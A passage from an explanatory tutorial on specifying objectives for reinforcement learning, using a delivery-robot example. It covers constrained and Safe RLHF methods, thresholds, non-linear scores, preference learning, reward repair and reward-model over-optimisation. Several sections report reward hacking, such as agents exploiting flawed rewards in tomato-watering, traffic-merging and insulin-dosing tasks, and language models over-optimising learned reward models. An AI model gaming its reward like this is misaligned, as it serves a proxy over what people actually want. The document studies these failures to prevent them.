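Suppose the building gets so busy that even Careful has 3 bumps an hour. No behaviour then meets the limit of 2, so λ rises every hour for as long as the robot runs, and parcels soon count for almost nothing. Ramirez and colleagues see a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning that the limit may be impossible, but the designer has to watch for it. The same growth can happen when the limit is possible but the agent takes a long time to learn how to meet it. Roy and colleagues' normalisation handles this second case.

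Even a feasible limit can lead to unstable training. The robot in the table switches immediately to the best policy for each new λ, but a real agent needs time to relearn, and λ keeps moving in the meantime. At about iteration 382,000 of one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, λ passed the point where the behaviour should have changed, but the behaviour didn't change until about iteration 390,000. By then λ had overshot, so it took longer to come back. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, comes with the advice that too large a step size makes λ oscillate and too small a step size slows learning. With a step size of 0.02, the robot would spend 38 hours on Fast before its first switch.

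Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a solution from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier depends only on the accumulated excess over the limit. They add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing:

λ = K₁ × (accumulated excess) + K₂ × (current excess) + K₃ × (recent rise in cost)

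The multiplier then rises as soon as violations start to increase, and drops back sooner. This reduced the oscillation, but the designer now has to set three numbers instead of one step size. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces this controller with one that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. The problem is evidently still open, and the new controller was tested only in simulation.

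The agent also breaks limits while it learns. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports that its agent at first followed the demand for power while violating its temperature limits, and began to respect them only as the multipliers grew. The learned multipliers led to fewer violations than any fixed value in the comparison. The early violations rule out the plain method for training on a real plant, though they matter little in a simulator.

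A limit on an expected cost restricts only the average, so it permits any pattern of violations that keeps the average within the limit. Meeting the limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it in a new building, although Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty gives no better guarantee.

### Constraints on language models

Language-model developers face the same choice when they balance helpfulness against safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores the answers. Safe RLHF, a variant that Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on labels of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model on labels of which is more harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the resulting problem as maximising the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. Safe RLHF adjusts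 a multiplier during training and keeps the usual KL penalty.

Because the limit applies to the average cost over prompts and answers, a model can meet it while still giving some dangerous answers. In the version that *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes, costs can be negative. Suppose a harmless answer costs −1, a dangerous one costs 9 and the limit is 0. A model that gives one dangerous answer for every nine harmless ones meets the limit exactly, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. According to the paper, many methods accept a limit on the average because a limit on every answer is hard to train for. The paper also criticizes Safe RLHF for needing three trained models (for reward, for cost and for the answers), which takes a lot of memory and computing power.

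Later work tries to tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF offers no probabilistic guarantee of safety, and proposes a constraint that should hold with high confidence. Its experiments used three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs and not just the average, which can hide one dangerous answer in ten. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes. All of these limits apply to the cost model's scores, so none of them catches a harmful answer that the cost model rates as harmless.

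Stability is a problem here too. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that some methods assume training can find the exact best policy for each multiplier, which a large neural network may be unable to represent. It proposes a method designed to make the final policy stable, so that developers can release the last model rather than an average of many. This matters more to language model developers than to the robot's designer, because they can't easily release a model that alternates between two behaviours. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead returns to a fixed penalty.

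### Ranking objectives in order of priority

A designer can also avoid weights by ranking the objectives by importance. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. If avoiding bumps ranks first, the agent chooses Careful, however few parcels it delivers. Exact ties are rare when outcomes vary continuously, so the lower objectives seldom affect the choice.

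A thresholded lexicographic ordering treats all options that meet an objective's threshold as equally good on that objective. With a threshold of 2 bumps, Moderate and Careful tie on bumps, and Moderate wins on parcels. The threshold resembles a constraint, but the robot can still choose when no behaviour meets it. If every behaviour has more than 2 bumps, the robot picks the one with the fewest, and no multiplier grows without bound.

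The sudden change at the threshold is a problem when the agent's estimates are noisy. Under a weighted sum, a small error can only make the agent pick an option whose score is nearly as good. With a threshold, an error that lowers an option's estimated bumps from 2.05 to 1.95 makes an unacceptable option look acceptable, and choosing it may completely change the parcels delivered.

Thresholds can also make an agent stop acting. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert tested this in a small simulated world called BreakableBottles, where an agent carries bottles along a corridor. It can hold two at a time, but when it does, it may drop one, which breaks. During training, an agent with a safety threshold sometimes picked up two bottles and stalled, because it couldn't put one down and every step forward carried too much risk of violating the threshold.

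### Scores that are not linear

The alternative that Smith and colleagues propose is to bend each objective's score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains. Their function, SFELLA, turns an objective's value x into

ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 becomes 1.4, and a loss of 3 becomes −19.1. The designer doesn't need to set a threshold, and the agent always has some reason to improve on every objective.

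In BreakableBottles, agents with SFELLA made fewer mistakes while learning than thresholded agents, but both performed equally well by the end. In a box-pushing puzzle, however, the thresholded agent did better overall. When the researchers rescaled the safety reward across their four worlds, SFELLA did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2.

They also compared SFELLA with an earlier function, −e^(−x), in a world with food, drink and gold. The earlier function flattens out so quickly that gains soon stop mattering. At the highest value of gold they tried, the agent using it spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 258 for the agent using SFELLA. The agent using the earlier function also collected gold less often as gold became more valuable.

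SFELLA has no explicit weights, but the choice of units affects the ranking as weights would. Fast, with 10 parcels and 4 bumps, scores ln 11 + 1 − e⁴, or about −51. Moderate scores about −4.4 and Careful scores 1.6, so Careful wins. If the designer counts bumps in tens, Fast's 4 bumps become 0.4, and Fast wins with 1.91, against 1.72 for Moderate and 1.61 for Careful. Smith and colleagues list this calibration of scales among the main open problems of their approach.

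With any non-linear score, it also matters whether the designer scores each run separately or scores the averages across runs, as it did with the building manager's rule. Suppose several bumps in one hour are much worse than the same number spread out, so the score is the number of parcels minus 0.4 times the square of the number of bumps.

| Behaviour | Each hour scored, then averaged | Averages scored |
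|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Moderate | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Careful | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half Fast, half Careful | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Moderate wins if each hour is scored separately, but the mix wins if only the averages are scored. This is because the mix's average of 2 bumps gives a penalty of 1.6, while its actual hours have penalties of 6.4 and 0.

The two versions also need different training. To score each hour, the designer can let the robot count its bumps and penalise the first by 0.4, the second by 1.2, the third by 2.0 and the fourth by 2.8. These add up to the squared penalty, and an ordinary algorithm can maximise the result. When the score uses averages, the penalty for one more bump is 0.8 parcels times the average number of bumps so far. The robot should work as Careful when that average is above 1.875 bumps an hour, because the penalty is then over 1.5 parcels, and as Fast when it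 is below. The penalty behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, and the robot switches back and forth around a slightly better mix than half and half.

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post asked whether these methods are simply a single objective with a more complicated formula. That is a fair description when the agent scores each run separately. A score computed from averages across runs is also a single formula, but Skalse and Abate's results imply that ordinary rewards generally can't reproduce it.

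### When luck decides what happens next

Standard algorithms can fail when the objective scores average outcomes and the environment is random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a game called Space Traders. The agent flies a ship to another planet and back, choosing a route for each leg. The indirect route is slow but never fails, the direct route is faster but succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting takes no time but succeeds 85% of the time. The aim is to finish as quickly as possible on average, with at least an 88% chance of completing the trip.

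The best fixed plan is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Q-learning with a thresholded ordering finds a slower plan. Once the ship has reached the other planet, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, which is above the threshold, so the agent takes it. But the overall success rate also includes trips that failed on the way out. Going direct both ways would succeed only 81% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the agent has to fly out by the indirect route. The resulting plan also succeeds 90% of the time, but takes 19.9 units on average.

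The agent bases each decision on information about its current trip, while the threshold applies to all trips. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* tested several fixes, with 20 training runs for each.

| Method | Runs that ended with the best plan |
|---|---|
| Thresholded Q-learning | 1 |
| The same, with a learning rate that falls to zero | 0 |
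| Reward of −1 for a failed trip | 10 |
| Reward of −1, with a learning rate that falls to zero | 20 |
| Reward of −1, with an extra stop on the direct route out | 0 |
| Agent tracks averages over all trips | 15 |

A falling learning rate removes the noise from the estimates, but without the new reward, this only made the agent settle on the wrong plan every time. The penalty for failure helps because a ship that has flown out directly arrives with an expected reward of −0.1 on its record, from the one trip in ten that fails. Taking the direct route home would add 0.8, for a total of 0.7. This is below 0.76, the equivalent of the 88% threshold on the new scale, so the agent chooses the indirect route. If an extra stop on the way out separates the choice of route from the moment of failure, the −0.1 disappears from the record and the penalty no longer helps. Tracking averages over all trips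 depends less on the map, but in the five runs where the agent missed the best plan with this method, it settled on one with only an 85% chance of success.

A Lagrangian method would avoid this particular problem, because at each value of the multiplier the agent maximises an ordinary weighted sum. In Space Traders, the agent would teleport out on four trips in five, fly out indirectly on the fifth and always return indirectly. Its average chance of success would be 88% and its average time 11.2 units, which is faster than any single plan that meets the threshold. But on the four trips in five that begin with teleporting, the crew would have an 85% chance of getting home.

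## Learning the objective from people's preferences

Constraints and non-linear scores still require the designer to express a judgement in numbers. Preference learning only requires people to watch two runs and say which is better, and many find this easier.

### From choices to a reward

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people usually choose the run with the higher return but sometimes choose the other, most often when the returns are close. If runs A and B have returns G(A) and G(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

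P(A over B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

The probability that a person prefers one behavior to another depends only on the difference between the two behaviors' returns. It is 50% if the returns are equal, 73% if the first behavior's return is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

To fit the reward, an algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the answers:

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

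Here P is the probability that the person prefers A, and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's answer. Suppose someone prefers Careful to Fast. At w = 1, Careful scores 4 and Fast scores 6, so the model gives this answer a probability of 12% and the loss is 2.13. At w = 2, the scores are 4 and 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Fitting the model to this answer therefore raises w. If this were the only answer, w would increase without limit, so the algorithm also needs answers that favour a lower w.

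Designers mainly use the same model either to infer the weights of reward terms they have written or to learn the whole reward.

### Choosing questions that reveal the weights

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, inferred weights for a simulated car. Their method keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates it after each answer:

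P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

It also designs each question by searching for two runs such that the person's answer will rule out as many weights as possible, whichever run they prefer. Suppose the delivery robot's w could be anything from 0 to 3, and the person never makes a mistake. Fast and Careful tie at w = 1.5, so either answer rules out half the range. Moderate and Careful tie at w = 1, so if the person prefers Careful, the answer rules out only a third. The first question is better for this reason. When people can make mistakes, an answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out.

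In their driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that this method approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively. But the computer has to solve an optimisation problem before each question, while the person waits. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) generate ten questions at a time and discard near-duplicates. The person has to answer more questions in total but spends less time waiting.

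The most informative questions can be strange. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, show one that asks people to choose between a car that repeatedly hits another and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. Their method instead asks people to compare the best runs for two different but plausible sets of weights. These runs look more like real driving. Interactive Reward Tuning gets more from each question by asking people to compare groups of behaviours.

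### When no weights fit the answers

If a person prefers Moderate to both Fast and Careful, no w fits both answers, because Moderate never scores highest. The algorithm will still return the w with the lowest cross-entropy loss, which is 1.5. At that value, Moderate scores 1 less than each of the others, so the model gives each of the person's answers a probability of only 27%, worse than the 50% from a coin toss.

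An algorithm that could choose the sign of each weight would match both answers by penalizing parcels and rewarding bumps. With −1 for each parcel and +1.5 for each bump, Fast scores −4, Moderate −3 and Careful −4. But Clumsy, with 5 parcels and 3 bumps, scores −0.5, higher than all three. Katz and colleagues prevent this by defining every term so that more is better and allowing no negative weights.

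The better solution is a new term. If each bump costs 0.5 and having more than two bumps in an hour costs an extra 4, the scores are

- Fast: 10 − 2 − 4 = 4
- Moderate: 6 − 1 = 5
- Careful: 4

Moderate now wins both comparisons. With preferences, the designer doesn't have to guess the weights, but the reward can still express only what its terms allow. A poor fit can reveal that a term is missing. The person may also have made a mistake, which the designer can check by asking the same questions again. If the answers stay the same, the next step is to ask what is good about Moderate.

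An algorithm can also learn a missing reward term from people's preferences. Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated manoeuvres. Their basic reward had four terms, for staying in lane, keeping to a speed, driving straight and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, a small neural network trained separately on each driver's answers. On 75 new comparisons, the fifth term improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The four original terms already predicted the remaining driver's choices better than anyone else's, so there was probably little left to learn. Adding more than one learned term gave no significant further improvement.

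The learned term is harder to interpret than the others. For one driver, Katz and colleagues could see that it rewarded driving straight ahead, but they could plot only a few of its inputs at a time. A designer who wants a readable reward can use the learned term as a guide for writing one by hand.

### Learning the whole reward

In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors introduced what became the standard way to learn a reward without hand-written terms. A neural network estimates the reward at each step of a run, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the totals for two runs to predict how likely a person is to prefer one over the other. The agent trains on the estimated reward, people compare some of its new runs, and the network learns from their choices.

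A neural network can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum of a few terms, but it needs more data, and even a lot may not be enough. Muslimani and colleagues converted human ratings of two simulated robots into comparisons, about 9,900 per person for a reaching arm and 5,700 for a hopping robot, and trained reward networks on them. Hopping agents trained on rewards learned with a cross-entropy loss averaged 991 points on the true reward, compared with 2,540 for agents trained directly on the true reward.

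The network also can't learn to penalise the delivery robot's third bump, however many comparisons people make, unless the robot's state includes the number of bumps so far.

### Treating hand-set weights as evidence

The weights a designer writes are also evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret them in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the delivery robot's designer tunes its weights in a building where the floors are always dry, and leaves the weight on wet floors at 0. A large penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer from the 0 how it should treat a wet floor.

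Let v be the weights the designer writes and w the weights that express what the designer really wants. The method assumes that

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × G)

where G is the return, scored with w, of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights (it is not the KL coefficient). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

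Suppose the designer can write a weight of either 1, which produces Fast, or 2, which produces Careful, and β = 1. If the true weight is 1, Fast is worth 6 and Careful 4, so the designer writes 1 with probability 88%. The probability of writing 1 falls to 60% if the true weight is 1.4, and to 12% if it is 2. Writing 1 is therefore strong evidence against a true weight of 2 but weak evidence against 1.4. Ratner and colleagues later built on this model to combine weights from several environments.

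Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on its uncertainty by choosing the path with the best score under the worst plausible weights, because planning with the average of the possible weights would ignore how much they differ. They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map had dirt, grass and a target, and the reward favoured reaching the target and staying off the grass. The test map also had lava on 5% of its squares. A robot that took the reward literally sometimes drove through the lava, while the cautious robot usually avoided it, even when it had no lava sensor and saw only raw measurements. Both did much worse when they relied on a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

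A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. The experiments used simulated designers and linear rewards, and the method assumes that a designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. A designer who consistently underestimates the same danger would violate that assumption.

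### A loss that limits the effect of wrong answers

To fit weights automatically, Muslimani and colleagues used Soft-TAC, a loss based on a smoothed Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The coefficient itself is unsuitable because a small change in a weight usually leaves its count of correctly ranked pairs unchanged. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α[G(A) − G(B)])

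Here y is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. Because tanh runs from −1 to 1, no single answer can add more than 2 to the total before averaging. With cross-entropy, the loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a ranking that the person rejected, and the answer continues to influence the weights.

For the person who prefers Moderate, minimizing cross-entropy gives w = 1.5, which gets both answers wrong. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss is 1.76 at that weight but 1.02 at w = 0 or w = 3, where the reward matches one answer and nearly ignores the other. This is useful if the ignored answer was a mistake, but if both answers were sincere, it hides the evidence that the reward is missing a term.

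Muslimani and colleagues prove that random errors don't change the best reward under Soft-TAC, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. This holds even if some pairs are harder to judge than others. However, the proof applies in the limit where α grows without bound and the curve becomes the original count. That count is hard to optimise, so people would use a finite α, for which the guarantee doesn't hold exactly.

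They tested the method in Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, they compared 56 recordings of the game's built-in drivers in pairs and preferred the recording with the shorter lap time in each pair, which gave 1,429 preferences. The algorithm learned only the weight on progress along the track, and the other weights stayed fixed.

| Reward used for training | Weight on progress | Average lap time in seconds | Incomplete laps |
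|---|---|---|---|
| Game's default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

Some of the preferences conflicted with the learned reward. With a cross-entropy loss, their gradients cancelled those from the other preferences, and the weight stopped rising at 0.5.

Another 118 preferences described aggressive and timid driving. For the timid style, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.8 for cross-entropy. Its agents had fewer collisions than agents with the default reward but finished further back. For the aggressive style, Soft-TAC removed nearly all of the collision penalty and raised the reward for overtaking. Its agents hit other cars and left the track more often than those with the default reward, but they did not overtake significantly more or finish higher.

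These results show that a few comparisons can produce distinct driving styles, but the comparisons came from lap times and driving statistics, not human raters. Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy is less certain on human judgements. In Lunar Lander, with 148 human comparisons, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that chance could explain. The differences for the reaching arm and the hopping robot weren't statistically significant either.

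### Repairing a hand-written reward with preferences

A designer who has already written a mostly sensible reward may not want to discard it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, revised in January 2026, keep the written reward and learn a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The method needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or a copy of some human demonstrations. It then repeats four steps:

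1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Pair its runs with runs from the reference policy.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Update the correction, a neural network, to fit all the answers so far.

Many corrections to the written reward would fit the same preferences. If people prefer a reference run to one of the agent's runs, the algorithm could raise the reward for the reference run or lower it for the agent's. The method favours lowering it, because raising it may only teach the agent to copy a mediocre reference policy. The method also keeps the correction small wherever the written reward already matches people's preferences. Both tendencies weaken as the repairs progress, so the correction can eventually also raise rewards that are too low.

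Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards.

| Task | Behaviour under the written reward | Preferences per update |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Stays at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep motorway speeds high | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Keeps costs low at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
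| Pandemic rules | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

They compared the repair method with methods that learned a reward from scratch, other methods that corrected the written reward, and one that used no preferences and only kept the agent close to the reference policy. After two updates, the repair method did best on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end, no other method had overtaken it on any task. It also did better than the reference policy on all four tasks, and it worked about as well when the reference policy was random.

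Learning from scratch failed on the tomato grid. People would prefer runs that visit more tomatoes, so the network learned to reward every visit. The agent then stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly, although only the first visit waters it.

Each result averages only three training runs, and a computer generated all the preferences by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the true reward. Two updates of the pandemic reward required 12,482 preferences. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about 35 hours, and comparing two pandemic policies over 192 time steps would probably take longer than ten seconds. Each update compares each of 79 runs with each of 79 others, so ranking the runs might take less work than judging every pair.

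### Inconsistent answers

Preference learning depends on people giving answers that reflect what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two large sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. This was routine for the typical rater, not just for a careless few. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a small change in a prompt can matter.

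More worryingly, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters didn't notice when someone swapped their choice for the option they had rejected, an effect earlier research calls choice blindness. Reward models learned from the resulting unstable labels without any visible change in standard measures of quality. Using a language model as the judge instead didn't solve the problem, because it relied on superficial cues.

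The Bradley–Terry model allows for some random mistakes by raters, and more comparisons average them out. A bias that raters share, such as a liking for flattery, is harder to correct, because neither more data nor Soft-TAC's theorem helps when most answers to a question are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends asking raters how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they decide. All of these take more time per answer.

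### Wrong models of how people choose

People may also answer consistently but judge something other than total reward. Suppose one clip shows the delivery robot driving straight towards a distant customer, and another shows it wandering outside a customer's door before delivering a parcel. Only the second clip includes a delivery, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer it. But many would choose the first because the robot made better decisions in it.

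W. Bradley Knox and co-authors found in 2022 that regret predicts people's choices between short clips better than total reward does. Regret adds up how much each action costs compared with the best available action:

regret = Σ [value of the best action − value of the action taken]

The first clip has zero regret, while every wasted movement in the second adds to its regret. A learning algorithm can use regret in place of total reward, but calculating regret requires knowing the best policy, which takes a lot of computation to find in complex tasks.

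Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this problem in most of their tasks by comparing whole runs. If two runs start and end in the same state and the environment isn't random, regret and total reward predict the same choice. But a person's answer about a long run doesn't show which moment decided it, so the algorithm needs more answers to identify that moment.

### Over-optimised reward models

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices well can fail once an agent maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers to a prompt. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model also responds to an irrelevant feature, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer gets the highest score. The starting model gives that answer only 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time. Raters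 would seldom see it, and the reward model ranks the other two correctly.

Applying the exact solution for training with a KL penalty shows what happens as the penalty β gets smaller:

| β | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
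| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true quality improves at first and then collapses. This is reward-model over-optimisation.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when language models are optimised against learned reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against those. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. Using a gold model made the experiment repeatable, but its choices may differ from people's.

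Recent work has found the same pattern in other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached its best gold score, 31.2% on a separate and harder test, after about 240 steps. By step 600, its gold score had fallen, while its training score had risen to 72%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a related failure in insulin dosing, where the repaired reward worked at first but led to worse treatment when agents trained on it for much longer. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update may have caused a similar problem, although OpenAI's account doesn't settle this.

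An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they favour particular behaviours, because training selects for those behaviours. In the example with three answers, a few comparisons that include the rare answer would expose the error.

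Developers can therefore collect new comparisons as the model changes and refit the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. A larger KL penalty or stopping training earlier also limits the damage, provided the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The reward can't show this, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

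### Averaging over people who disagree

Suppose six of the ten people who work in the delivery robot's building prefer Fast to Careful, and four prefer Careful. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this split at w = 1.4. An agent that maximises the resulting reward will always choose Fast, so the 60% majority determines every choice. The model treats the other four people's answers as noise, although each of those four may have answered consistently.

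Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the criticism that a single score learned from human feedback may represent the average person and neglect minorities. One reply is to learn a separate score for each person and combine the scores with a rule that favours whoever does worst. For example, a courier might have a w of 0.5 and a nurse a w of 2.25.

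| Behaviour | Courier | Nurse | Sum | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Fast has the highest sum of scores. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Careful ranks first. Careful also ranks first under the Nash function, which multiplies the scores and takes the root of the product.

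The choice between these rules matters because comparisons don't show whether one person's point is worth as much as another's. Doubling all of the courier's scores would double the courier's influence on the sum. It would leave the Nash ranking unchanged, because every Nash score would be multiplied by the same factor, but it could change the Gini ranking. Neither the Nash rule nor the Gini function is neutral, since someone has to decide how much priority the worst-off person should get.

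Another approach is to keep the scores separate, train a set of policies on the Pareto front and let people choose one by discussion or a vote. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this takes time and is subject to the known problems of voting systems. Treating each person as an objective is also difficult with many people, because most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most research covers two to four.

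## Stating the objective in words

Instead of comparing runs in pairs, the delivery robot's designer could tell it to "deliver quickly, but avoid more than the occasional bump." This describes Moderate, with 6 parcels and 2 bumps an hour, which no value of w selects. In a sentence, the designer can set a limit and ask for speed within it. But the designer hasn't said how many bumps count as occasional. The robot should work as Fast if 4 an hour is still occasional, but as Careful if only one a week is.

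When an objective is stated in words, the interpreter has to decide how much each part of it counts. A language model can do this once, before the agent starts work, by translating the words into weights. If the designer turns them into a rubric instead, a judge model interprets the criteria each time it scores a training run. A developer can also train a language model to follow written principles, which the model then interprets whenever it acts.

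### From words to weights

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to search unfamiliar houses for an object. Its reward had five terms: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and staying safe by avoiding collisions and places where it could get stuck. The policy took the reward weights as input, so a user's wishes only had to be translated into five numbers. For a search at midnight near a sleeping child, for example, the researchers suggest a weight of 0.7 on safety, 0.3 on exploring and 0 on speed.

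The study compared three ways to set the reward weights. In the first, a person steered the robot through one search, and an algorithm looked for the weights that made those actions most likely under the policy. In the second, a person compared runs, and the Bradley–Terry model linked choices of a single run to the weights. In the third, a person wrote an instruction, and ChatGPT, given a description of the task and the five reward terms, proposed weights.

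For comparisons, the researchers also tried showing two groups of runs instead of two single runs. All the runs in a group came from the same weights, which made the difference between the groups easier to see.

They measured how close the inferred weights a came to the weights b that experts had chosen for five scenarios, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + … + a₅b₅) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The similarity is 1 if both sets of weights are in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no term in common. In a second test, people read a scenario and saw two runs, one made for that scenario and one made for another. They picked the run that fitted better, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

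| What the person provided | Similarity to the experts' weights | Correct run preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One instruction, with ChatGPT reasoning step by step | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The instruction took the least effort and came second in the test with people. ChatGPT's weights had a similarity of 0.614 to the experts', which may be little better than ignoring the instruction and weighting all five terms equally. Each scenario gave priority to one or two terms, and equal weights would score 0.63 against an expert who split everything evenly between two terms and 0.45 against an expert who put everything on one. Giving ChatGPT six worked examples as well lowered the similarity to 0.482. Current models are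 far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023 and would probably come closer to the experts' weights.

The two columns rank the methods differently partly because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, every w below 1.5 produces Fast. How close a method's weights are to an expert's is therefore only a rough guide to whether the robot will do what the person wanted.

Weights can also have effects that the user didn't mention. The robot found the object in 60% of searches with equal weights, but in only 50% when safety had four times the weight of each other term. A user who asks the robot to be careful may not expect it to fail more often.

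For the delivery robot, even a perfect translator would lose the limit, because it can only output a value of w. Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences are linear and leave non-linear ones to later work. A language model that writes reward code could add a penalty for the third bump, but this would still require interpreting "occasional" as two. The designer could at least read that number in the code and correct it before training.

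### From words to a rubric

With a rubric, the objective stays in words until a judge model scores the result. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

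They then compared two ways to turn the rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a fixed weighted sum combines the results:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights to 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall. In the second, the judge receives all the criteria and their labels, weighs them itself, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

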